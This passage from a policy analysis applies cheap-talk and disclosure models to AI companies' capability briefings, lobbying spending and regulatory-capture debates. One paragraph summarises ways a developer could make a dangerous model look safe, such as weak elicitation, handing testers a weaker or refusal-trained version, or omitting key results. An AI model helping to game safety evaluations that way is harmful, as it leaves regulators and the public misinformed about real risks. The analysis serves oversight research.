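| No new regulation | Today's systems are manageable | Legislators act on hazards they believe in |
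| No forced delay | Our tests found nothing alarming | Every month of waiting costs sales and part of a lead |
| Light security demands | A thief would gain little from our system | Strict security costs money and slows researchers down |
| No copying by rivals | Progress is ordinary | Competitors pursue a method once they know it works |

The same company can have reasons to overstate some of its model's abilities and understate others. It might tell an agency that the model writes excellent software but would be little help to a hacker. These claims are in tension because writing good code and finding flaws in code are related skills, and an alert official would ask how both can be true. A company that fears regulation has reason to understate its model's hacking ability, but one that wants to sell the model to cyber defenders has reason to overstate it.

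*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds two reasons why developers might withhold information. They may hold back the results of stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. And if a company reported that it had moved much more computing power into automating its own research, competitors might race to match it, though an official who sympathised with this concern could still need to know the amount.

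### When talk costs nothing

If an executive tells a senator that next year's model will do a month's work in an hour, the senator can't check the claim, and the executive faces no penalty for making it. Economists call such claims cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much of it a rational listener can believe.

Suppose that a system's capability is a number between 0 and 1. The company knows the number, but the official considers every value equally likely. The official wants policy, such as how much public land and electricity to commit to AI, to match capability. The company wants policy to exceed capability by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one it wants. The university lectures *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) and *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky,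 2024) solve this version.

With b = 0.1, the official can't simply believe exact figures. If they did, a company at 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the policy it wanted. A sensible official would start subtracting from the reports, the company would add more to compensate, and the figures would stop being informative.

A cruder message can survive. Let the company say only whether capability is below or above some cutoff c. On hearing "below", the official sets policy at the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "above", they set it at (1 + c)/2. A company exactly at the cutoff wants policy at c + b, and the arrangement holds only if that company doesn't care which message it sends. Its preferred policy must therefore lie halfway between the two on offer:

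c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = ¼ + c/2

Solving for c gives a cutoff of ½ − 2b. With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two policies are 0.15 and 0.65. A company at 0.3 wants a policy of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. Companies below 0.3 prefer the low policy and companies above it prefer the high one, so no company has a reason to lie.

Jiang shows that splitting the scale into N ranges works only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. That allows up to two ranges at b = 0.1, three at b = 0.05 (with cutoffs at about 0.13 and 0.47), and seven at b = 0.01. Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff between two ranges falls to zero and the official learns nothing from what the company says. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof of the general result, but the theorem itself is correct.

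"Below 0.3" places the system fairly precisely, while "above 0.3" covers everything from a mediocre system to the best one possible. An admission of weakness is therefore much more informative than a claim of strength when it comes from a company that wants to look capable.

The official also can't put the cutoff wherever is convenient. Suppose they ask whether capability exceeds 0.5, perhaps because a rule applies from there. If they believed the answer, they would set policy at 0.75 for a yes and 0.25 for a no. A company at 0.45 wants policy at 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say yes. Every company between 0.4 and 0.5 would lie for the same reason. A yes-or-no question about a capability threshold can force an executive to answer truthfully only if someone can check the answer.

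The company suffers from this too. The official's average squared error is 0.083 with no message and 0.031 with the two-range message. The company bears the same error, plus a fixed loss of 0.01 because it never gets quite the policy it wants. Before it knows how its next system will turn out, even a biased company would expect to do better if it could commit to telling the truth, which gives it a selfish reason to accept outside tests.

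The same derivation applies, with the bias reversed, to a company that wants to seem less capable. Policy now stands for the strictness of safeguards, and the company wants it lower by b. The cutoff becomes ½ + 2b, or 0.7 when b is 0.1, and the more precise message is now "above 0.7". If a company that dreads regulation tells officials that its model is dangerous, they should take it very seriously, whereas the same statement from a company that profits from looking powerful carries much less information.

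So an official has to know what the company wants to interpret what it says properly, and for a frontier AI company this is rarely obvious. But the official can still learn something without knowing. Suppose the company is equally likely to want policy 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower than the official does, and the official can't tell which. Two messages can still be informative. Upward-leaning companies say "high" when the true value is above 0.4 and downward-leaning ones when it is above 0.6, and the official responds with 0.74 to "high" and 0.26 to "low". The average squared error is about 0.026, slightly lower than when the official knew that the company leaned upward, because the two kinds of exaggeration partly cancel out.

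A company's comparison of two things can be credible even when its claims about how good each one is are not. In an example that Wolitzky teaches, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one but doesn't care which, so the buyer learns nothing from being told that both are excellent. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also helps the buyer. An official might learn more by asking whether a model is better at hacking or at biology than by asking how good it is at either. This depends on the company not caring which answer the official believes, but a company with a hacking product to sell would care.

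All these results describe the most that talk can convey. There is always another equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own) in which the company's statements carry no information and the official ignores them. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that when misreporting carries even a small penalty, the most informative outcome survives and the uninformative one generally does not.

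### When the company can show evidence

If officials run a test themselves, the company can refuse it but can't fake the result. This is verifiable disclosure, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. In their setting, it is surprisingly hard for an informed party to keep withholding information.

Suppose companies want to look capable, each has a verified score between 0 and 1, and only those above 0.9 reveal theirs. The official then assumes that a silent company scores below 0.9, or 0.45 on average. Every company between 0.45 and 0.9 would now do better by revealing its score. Once they do, the official assumes an average of 0.225 for those still silent, so the companies above that reveal theirs too. This continues until only the lowest-scoring company has nothing to gain by revealing its score. Smith teaches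 the same argument in *Voluntary Disclosure; Product Markets*, using students who decide whether to reveal their grades.

When a company withholds test scores, an official should assume the worst, but what counts as the worst depends on what the company wants to hide. A company that shows no scores on office work probably has poor ones. If it shows no scores on tests of whether its model helps amateurs make pathogens, the safe assumption is that they are high.

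In practice, disclosure is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experiment on markets where buyers can't judge AI quality, notes that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even news that rivals couldn't use. In his model, the listener doesn't know whether the manager has any news, so a company that withholds a bad test result looks the same as one that never ran the test.

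Let q be the probability that evidence exists. A company with evidence reveals it only above some threshold T, and at T it must do equally well by staying silent. Silence comes from companies with no evidence, whose average capability is ½, and from companies hiding results below T, whose average is T/2. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

T = [(1 − q) × ½ + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

This simplifies to qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0. For q = 0.5, the solution is T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The table gives solutions for other values of q, and its third column shows the results of the mirror-image calculation for a company that wants to look harmless.

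| Chance that evidence exists | A company that wants to look capable reveals only results above | A company that wants to look harmless reveals only results below | Chance that silence hides a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 78% |

The third column is worrying because an official who is 80% sure that a company has tested its model for a dangerous ability will still never see a result from the top 31% of the scale, where the results that matter are. An official who is 95% sure will still never see a result from the top 18%.

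Officials can shift a company's threshold for disclosure by finding out whether it ran a test, even if they never see the score. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has received information. Officials could ask only whether the company ran the test, and on what date. If it did, an honest answer would prevent it from withholding the score by appearing to have none, and an employee or contractor can contradict a false answer.

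A company can also avoid creating the evidence. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a speaker who has to pay for information and chooses how much to acquire. She passes on everything she learns, so her bias instead affects what she chooses to investigate. An official could therefore receive a completely frank briefing from a company that had deliberately avoided gathering the evidence.

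A developer has many options between not looking for dangerous abilities and not reporting them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists ways a developer could make a dangerous model look safe. It could put little effort into drawing out the dangerous ability, give outside testers a weaker version or one trained to refuse, skip a relevant test, or leave out a key result. Several of these tricks turn apparently hard evidence back into cheap talk, because a score reveals little if the tester can't be sure which model produced it. The agenda leaves open whether companies would tell the government if they found evidence that their systems were "scary or dangerous".

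Disclosure can also harm the company. If the harm from revealing a result is 0.1 on the same scale, the company stays silent about any result below 0.2, even when everyone knows it has one. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) deals with proprietary information, whose release changes the firm's future earnings. For an AI company, the obvious example is a training method that others could copy.

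Smith's lecture distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that attracts them. If an AI company shows that it has a long lead, rivals may give up that line of work, so it has good reason to publicize the lead. If it shows that a cheap new method works, rivals will adopt the method. The same company could therefore publicize its results without disclosing how it got them.

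The lecture also mentions a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which better news about a firm makes another party more likely to take an action that harms it. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate results. The model fits a capability briefing well if the other party is a regulator. The company would show officials results impressive enough to win support and withhold both disappointing and frightening ones.

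### Officials and investors listening together

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines why people make some claims in public and others in private. Its model has two possible states of the world and two listeners. The outcome depends on how much the speaker gains from telling each listener the truth rather than the opposite.

Suppose a company wants investors to think its system is strong, but wants officials to think it is weak so that they leave the company alone. The figures below are invented to illustrate the model.

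| True state | Gain from telling officials the truth | Gain from telling investors the truth | Gain from telling both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is strong | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| The system is weak | +2 | −1 | +1 |

In a private briefing, a company with a strong system would tell officials that its system is weak, so officials can't believe any company that claims weakness. Investors can't believe private claims of strength, because a company with a weak system would make them too. When a company addresses both audiences in public, it does better by telling the truth, whether its system is strong or weak. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. If investors' beliefs mattered much more, say +5 for strong and −5 for weak, a company with a weak system would lose 3 by admitting it in public, and every company would claim to be strong.

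Privacy can also make a company more candid. Suppose a company has found a serious flaw in its security and would like the government's help. Telling officials is worth +1 to the company, but investors finding out is worth -3, because they would sell their shares. The company will tell officials privately and say nothing in public. The economists call this subversion, because the presence of one audience prevents honest communication with the other. They also show that a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would be honest with both in public, but that the reverse doesn't hold.

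The model doesn't cover leaks, but it extends to them easily. If investors hear about a private briefing with probability λ, the company weighs their reaction by λ. In the security example, the company stays candid as long as the leak risk is below one third (1 − 3λ > 0). In the table, the company with a strong system becomes honest with officials once the leak risk exceeds two thirds (3λ > 2). Leak risk can therefore help or harm candour, depending on which way the company wanted to mislead officials.

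Journalists attended OpenAI's nominally private session in January 2025, so Altman's case there for expensive infrastructure is best read as a message to investors as much as to the officials present.

Executives who want different audiences to believe different things also tend to give vague ranges. In a 1994 model by Frank Gigler, which Jiang summarises, a manager wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news, and so discloses a range rather than an exact figure. In models of this type, the range is wider when the conflict between these aims is larger. Kevin Weil's "30 minutes to 30 days" at the January session is consistent with that, although an executive who simply wanted a memorable phrase might have said the same thing.

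Sometimes the speaker prefers to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay with the firm as long as they have a fair chance of getting it. The boss keeps both by giving no hint of who will be promoted. An AI company is in a similar position if investors keep funding it because its next system may be extraordinary, while officials hold off on intervening because the system may be ordinary. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that a speaker in such cases may refuse to talk in public but willingly make meaningless statements in private, so frequent private briefings are poor evidence that a company is being open.

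The paper leaves open what a listener should infer when someone reveals in private what they could have said in public. An official can at least ask the company why it chose to speak privately.

Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games and found that more information got through where the theory allows honest communication than where it allows only babbling. Adding another audience also changed what the speaker told the original one. The experiment supports the theory's logic better than it supports any prediction about Altman, because the subjects were not executives with billions of dollars at stake.

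Publishing assessors' findings involves the same trade-off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers outside assessors who work inside an AI company. If their findings stay private, companies may be more willing to let them in, but nobody outside can judge the quality of the review, and the company faces no public pressure to fix the problems the assessors find. The paper also describes a compromise in which the company can correct factual errors and request redactions of sensitive details, while the assessors keep control of the report.

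### Rival companies as witnesses

Senator Mike Rounds defended the closed Senate forum of 2023 against critics partly by arguing that the guests compete with one another. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) makes this argument precise and adds conditions that Rounds didn't mention. In the model, a decision maker consults two experts in turn, each of whom knows the truth and has a bias. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. When the biases are opposite, a longer debate that allows rebuttal may even reveal the whole truth.

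Two frontier AI companies that both want chips, power and light regulation are biased in the same direction. In this model, an official who checks OpenAI's briefing against Anthropic's does no better than one who hears only the less biased company. Critics of the industry, unions and firms that want stricter rules are better candidates for an expert with the opposite bias.

In Krishna and Morgan's model, both experts know the facts in dispute, but critics of AI companies don't know what is going on inside them. A rival has never used OpenAI's unreleased model, and a civil rights group has even less to go on. Opposing witnesses can correct an executive on released products, published research or how hard a problem is in general. For an unreleased model, the best-informed opponent may be someone who recently left the company.

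Wolitzky's lecture describes a stronger method for two experts who know the same facts. The official asks each separately and, if their answers differ, chooses a policy that both would hate, so neither has a reason to lie if the other is honest. To check capability claims, an official could question two teams from one company separately and order a full outside test if they disagree. The experts could still agree on a false story beforehand, and a company might decline a voluntary briefing.

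### Costly actions and penalties

A company's actions can inform officials when its claims can't, but only if a bluffing company would lose more by taking the action than it would gain from being believed. Suppose any company would gain 10 from convincing officials that its model is exceptionally powerful. Holding back a dangerous model from general sale costs the company only 6, because selling it would lead to lawsuits and security problems. Holding back an ordinary model, which wouldn't cause those problems, costs 14 in lost sales. Only a company with a dangerous model would hold it back, so officials can learn from the decision whether the model is dangerous.

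Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview may be an example of a costly signal. Giving up revenue is better evidence than a warning that costs nothing. But the cost may have been small if the company lacked the computing power to serve many customers, or if the publicity helped its next product. However large the cost was, the decision is evidence only to the extent that it would have cost a bluffing company more.

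*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) sets out four kinds of costly signal that states can use to reassure other states about powerful AI, and all four have rough equivalents for companies. A company ties its hands when it publishes a promise that would be embarrassing or illegal to break. It sinks a cost when it pays for an independent test and can't get the money back. It takes on instalment costs when it commits to hosting outside evaluators for years. It takes on a reducible cost when it builds a high-security facility and can recover part of the expense later through government work. The paper's game-theoretic models concern war and sovereignty, so only the categories apply to companies, and the models don't show how large a corporate signal has to be.

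Spending can also make a company's claims more credible. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies how a speaker who visibly destroys money can convey more than talk alone would. A huge data centre is a less clear signal. It shows that the company's leaders and lenders expect demand for AI, or that the company can borrow cheaply, but it is weak evidence of what the current model can do.

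Penalties work on the same principle, except that the cost follows the lie. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the lie

If a false claim is worth $1 billion in contracts and officials have a 5% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter it. If the chance is 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $2 billion. No legislature is likely to fine a company $20 billion for what an executive said at a meeting, so improving detection is more practical than raising penalties. Vague claims are the hardest to deter. Nobody can prove them false, so the chance of being penalized is close to zero, however large the penalty.

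A harsh penalty can drive honest companies away from voluntary briefings if officials can't distinguish an error from a lie. If an honest forecast turns out wrong one time in five, for example, a $2 billion penalty costs an honest company $400 million a briefing on average. It makes more sense to punish companies for misstating test results, which they knew when they spoke, than for making mistaken predictions.

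### How well the models fit real companies

These models describe games between two or three strategic players who usually meet once. Farrell and Gibbons explicitly leave out reputation, which might keep a speaker honest even when honesty is against their short-term interest. But the same companies brief the same committees year after year, and staff will listen less to an executive whose forecasts keep failing.

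The size of this effect depends on how long the company expects the relationship to last. Suppose a lie gains the company 10 today, being believed is worth 2 in every future year, and the company values each year 10% less than the one before. If the relationship never ends, being believed is worth 18 in total, so the company loses by lying. If the relationship lasts only three more years, the total is about 5, and the company gains by lying. Some leaders of AI companies say their industry's decisive period will end within a few years. If they believe it, they have less reason than a bank or a drug maker to protect their standing with officials in 2035. Officials also leave, and their successors may never learn what the company promised.

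Evidence from ordinary companies shows that the simple models predict too much concealment. Smith cites a 2020 study by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, which found that voluntary disclosure models couldn't explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may do so because they fear lawsuits or want to seem forthcoming. OpenAI's published warnings about Deep Research's weaknesses may be an example of this kind of disclosure. Such warnings make a company's other claims somewhat more believable, but admitting small faults is also an easy way to earn trust for large claims.

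Within a company, the researcher who ran a test, the executive who presents it and the lobbyist who arranged the meeting may know and want different things. A policy director can honestly report a result that a colleague chose selectively. Staff disagreements also make secrets harder to keep. An employee who thinks officials should see a result can tell them it exists, and in Dye's model that alone pushes the company to reveal more. More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed the 2026 petition on slowing AI, so companies can't count on their staff to agree with the official position.

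When applied to forecasts, the models' least realistic assumption is that the speaker knows the truth. A company knows its latest test scores, but nobody knows what next year's model will do. People who found AI companies are likely to be more optimistic about AI than most, and an executive can be sincere and still be very wrong. Penalties and cross-examination do little to reduce sincere error. A record of past forecasts helps more, because if an executive regularly predicts advances two years too early, an official can adjust for that whether or not the error is deliberate.

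Officials can sometimes distinguish strategic misstatement from sincere error by comparing what a company tells different audiences. A strategic speaker has reason to change the story when the listener's likely reaction changes, while a sincerely mistaken one will tell investors, regulators and new recruits much the same thing. If a company tells investors that its agents will soon replace whole departments but tells a labour committee that they will only assist workers, an official should ask which forecast the company uses in its own budget.

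## Lobbying records and interviews on what companies stood to gain

Economic models help only officials who know what a company wants, and lobbying reports are one of the few places where companies must disclose some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic barely lobbied the federal government before 2023. Anthropic first registered to lobby that year and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, when Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

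### What the companies spent

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 or $380,000 | $210,000 or $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | Just under $3 million | $3.1 million |
| January to September 2026 | About $3.75 million | About $5.64 million |

Outlets report different 2023 lobbying figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI, the lower figure comes from PowerMap (2026), a website that cites Senate filings, and the higher one from PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), which relays the Financial Times. For Anthropic, the lower figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* and the higher one from PowerMap. The 2024 row also comes from PowerMap. Raw Story reported OpenAI's total for 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's. The last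 row adds Infobae's third-quarter figures to the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

One published total for OpenAI's lobbying spending is probably wrong. The 2025 PYMNTS article reported that OpenAI spent $1.8 million in the first half of that year. But a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, nearly double its spending in the same months of 2025, which would put the 2025 figure at not much more than $1.1 million.

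The two companies are still a small part of the AI lobby. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 26% of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025, up from 11% in 2020.

These sums are good evidence that both companies came to care much more about federal policy, but not that they exaggerated, because a company with an accurate message also has to pay people to deliver it. Some of the increase was defensive. Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026 was its highest yet, and that June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company. Its models went offline and it scrambled to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*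 (2026).

### What the filings leave out

The law requires so little detail that the filings contain no capability claims to check, but they do list the issues each company lobbied on. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, President Trump's executive order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with each other, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

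A company may support or oppose a bill listed in its filings, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) pointed out. Nvidia also lobbied on export controls that quarter. The host of The Ezra Klein Show said in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that AI firms wanted those controls and chip makers didn't. The filings would look much the same if those positions were reversed.

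### Capability claims and the requests made alongside them

OpenAI's requests for data centres and electricity depend on the claim that the next systems will be worth what they cost to build. Executives discussed permits at the White House in September 2024, and Altman defended expensive infrastructure at the session in January 2025. That July he told regulators, officials and bankers at the Federal Reserve that government had to embrace AI, which "will be able to do everything better", as PYMNTS reported. Officials could not check that statement because it didn't specify a task or a date.

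A company asking for more power has good reason to overstate its case, because power lines take years to build and officials must decide long before they can see whether the models justified them. OpenAI went from three lobbyists in 2023 to 18 in 2024, and OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, linked such growth to the surge in data centre construction. The request may still have been reasonable. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, told Klein that from late 2023 the White House itself came to see electricity as a bottleneck. In his last weeks in office, Biden signed an order to speed up permits for data centres and their power supply.

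Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the government is both a huge potential customer and "a public validator of new technology approaches". An official who believes OpenAI's claims can therefore also help the company without giving it a contract or permit, because customers and investors may trust the official's judgment.

The case for chip export controls is that very powerful AI systems are coming soon and that China is close enough behind for chips to decide who gets them first. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, estimated that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind American ones. Controls help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia loses sales. But some of the evidence for the controls comes from outside American companies. Buchanan recalled that the head of DeepSeek had named the shortage of advanced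 chips as his firm's biggest obstacle, ahead of money or talent.

In June 2026 Altman asked Congress to fund more AI testing at the Commerce Department and to hire specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security for that work. He also asked legislators not to require government approval before a company releases a model. Stanciuc reported that Speaker Mike Johnson talked about a "light touch" framework after meeting with Altman. Altman's requests imply that the models are powerful enough for the government to examine but not dangerous enough for it to block. That position benefits a company with a product to release, though it could also be correct.

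A bigger testing office would help officials check what OpenAI tells them, which a power line or a chip ban would not. But testers who can't delay a release depend on the company's cooperation. Semafor reported that OpenAI was meanwhile encouraging key states to pass uniform laws that would add up to a national framework. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that the industry had spent the previous autumn backing Senator Ted Cruz's effort to override state AI laws altogether. Whether the industry prefers state or federal regulation seems to depend on which laws it expects from each.

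### What policy experts told interviewers

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is a study of regulatory capture, which it defines as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. It draws on 17 interviews with experts about how the industry influences US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European and British policy experts. None of the interviewees worked for an AI developer.

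The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two authors then coded the anonymous transcripts. The table below lists the channels that came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What respondents described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some risks and arguments, such as a race with China |
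| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, informational panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details about models, publicising favourable uses |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, jointly hosted events |

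Capability briefings combine several of these channels. An executive who demonstrates a model in private is advocating while also choosing which abilities the guests see, and benefits from knowing more about the technology than anyone else in the room. The former congressional staffer said companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", and compared it to arguing with the military about the military's own statistics. The same person described a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange's experts, many of them former senior officials, mixed useful information with points that suited the company. A listener may be unable to tell them apart, and refusing to listen would mean missing the useful information too.

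The respondents worried much more about weak regulation than about strict rules that shut out small competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against rivals, and one of them thought building regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run already cost a billion dollars. Most respondents didn't believe US policy had been captured.

"15 of 17" means that a channel came up as important in 15 interviews, after the interviewer had raised it. It doesn't measure how often companies use the channel or whether it works. The respondents were partly a convenience sample, only two had worked in Congress, and the questions covered only harmful influence. No respondent was asked to compare what a company claimed in a briefing with what its model could do. The study is decent evidence of what informed outsiders suspected in early 2024, before either company had a large lobbying operation.

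Researchers from Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon later searched news coverage of major AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found methods similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles rarely reveal what happened in closed meetings, though they can document public campaigns.

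### Two former White House advisers

Buchanan, who received the briefings, said in March 2025 that the labs had mostly given a general warning that they were inventing something very powerful, that it was coming sooner than officials thought, and that the government should get ready. He said he "never got discrete individual policy lobbying from the labs", and that the closest they came to a specific request was asking for a great deal of electricity, preferably in the United States.

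Buchanan also denied that the companies had asked for regulation. After they voluntarily promised to test their models for safety, the administration required the leading companies to share the results. He said the labs hadn't known this was coming and some disliked it.

His account is valuable because he wasn't on a company's payroll and had seen the government's side. But he helped make the policies he was defending, and a former official is unlikely to say that companies captured his office. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, so its lobbyists were presumably making requests, perhaps to Congress. Telling officials to "get ready" can also help a company more than a specific request, because officials who accept that transformative AI is two or three years away may approve power plants and chip controls without being asked.

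Buchanan attributed his confidence to "trend lines that looked very clear" from inside the White House. He didn't say in the interview whether he meant public benchmarks, intelligence or the companies' data. Officials' confidence therefore can't count as independent confirmation of the companies' claims unless it rested on something other than their briefings. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Klein had been far too certain about the arrival of human-level AI.

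Dean Ball was a senior adviser in the Trump White House's science office for four months in 2025 and led the work on its AI Action Plan. After leaving, he told the host of The Cognitive Revolution, in *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, that he didn't know "tremendously more" than the host about what went on inside frontier labs. He thought the host might even know more, because his own friendships with researchers had withered while he was in government. He typically had 30 to 40 unread messages, and many rules governed how he could ask companies for nonpublic information. An official in that position has little chance to check a briefing against other sources.

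### The charge that warnings are self-serving

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by frightening people, and blamed it for state laws he thought were hurting start-ups. That summer, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying that.

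The academic paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which "are not disinterested", and that public anxiety can push legislators to adopt rules that serve those companies. The AI Now Institute thinks the companies gain government support rather than protection from rivals. It describes Washington under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American firms in a race to build human-level AI, citing Buchanan's interview.

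These critics disagree about what the companies want. Companies using warnings to keep out rivals should be asking for licences and compulsory tests, while companies using them to win subsidies and permits should be asking for infrastructure and resisting controls. Altman's requests in 2025 and 2026 fit the second pattern better. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades, but it says large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

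The accusers have interests too, and Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture. Huang sells the chips that export controls keep out of China. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in start-ups, said Biden officials had told him in 2024 that the government would allow only two or three large AI companies. Buchanan replied that the administration's orders had promoted competition, but conceded that the cost of building frontier models favours large firms. An official who rejected the warning solely because of the motives behind it would have to reject the accusation for the same reason.

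The Washington Examiner reported that Amodei answered Sacks with a blog post about how closely Anthropic had worked with the administration. The post may have been politically wise, but it doesn't establish whether his warnings are accurate.

A motive makes a claim weaker evidence without making it false, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that a model can find serious security flaws. The company would certainly say so if it were true, and would say so 90% of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim raises the probability to

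0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 43%

If the company would make the claim whether or not it was true, the probability that it is true stays at 40%. The probability would fall below 40% only if companies were more likely to make the claim when it was false, and a desire for money or influence doesn't by itself imply that. The sensible response to a self-serving claim is to judge it by whatever other evidence there is.

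Anthropic stood to gain attention and customers from saying that its Mythos model was dangerously good at hacking. The Trump administration had little wish to believe this, having revoked Biden's safety-testing order on its first day. Yet by the spring of 2026 it considered Mythos a national security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In June it also halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. If the warnings were a sales tactic, they cost Anthropic a lot of business, though it may not have expected officials to act on them.

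### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In late November 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

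Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time when only a few months separate the leading American companies. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted the use of another inside the company. If the schedule was real, these were substantial sacrifices. An executive who only wanted to sound responsible could have published the essay without interrupting training.

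According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic had announced new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, and smaller research projects continued. It therefore had new products to sell during the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that its shares rose 8% to $99. A one-day price change can have many causes, but this one gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic would also have lost nothing by the delay if it had been short of chips or behind schedule anyway. An outsider would need its original training plan and computing contracts to rule that out.

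Along with the announcement, Amodei asked for legislation that would require independent testing and let regulators block both the training and the release of models they considered too risky. This is much closer to what Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting than anything Altman asked for that year. The former congressional staffer in Wei's study had described companies that try to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to bear the same costs.

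The details only partly fit that description. Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor, while Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. The legal minimum would bind Anthropic too, but a company that expects to be ahead when the law takes effect may lose less from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up.

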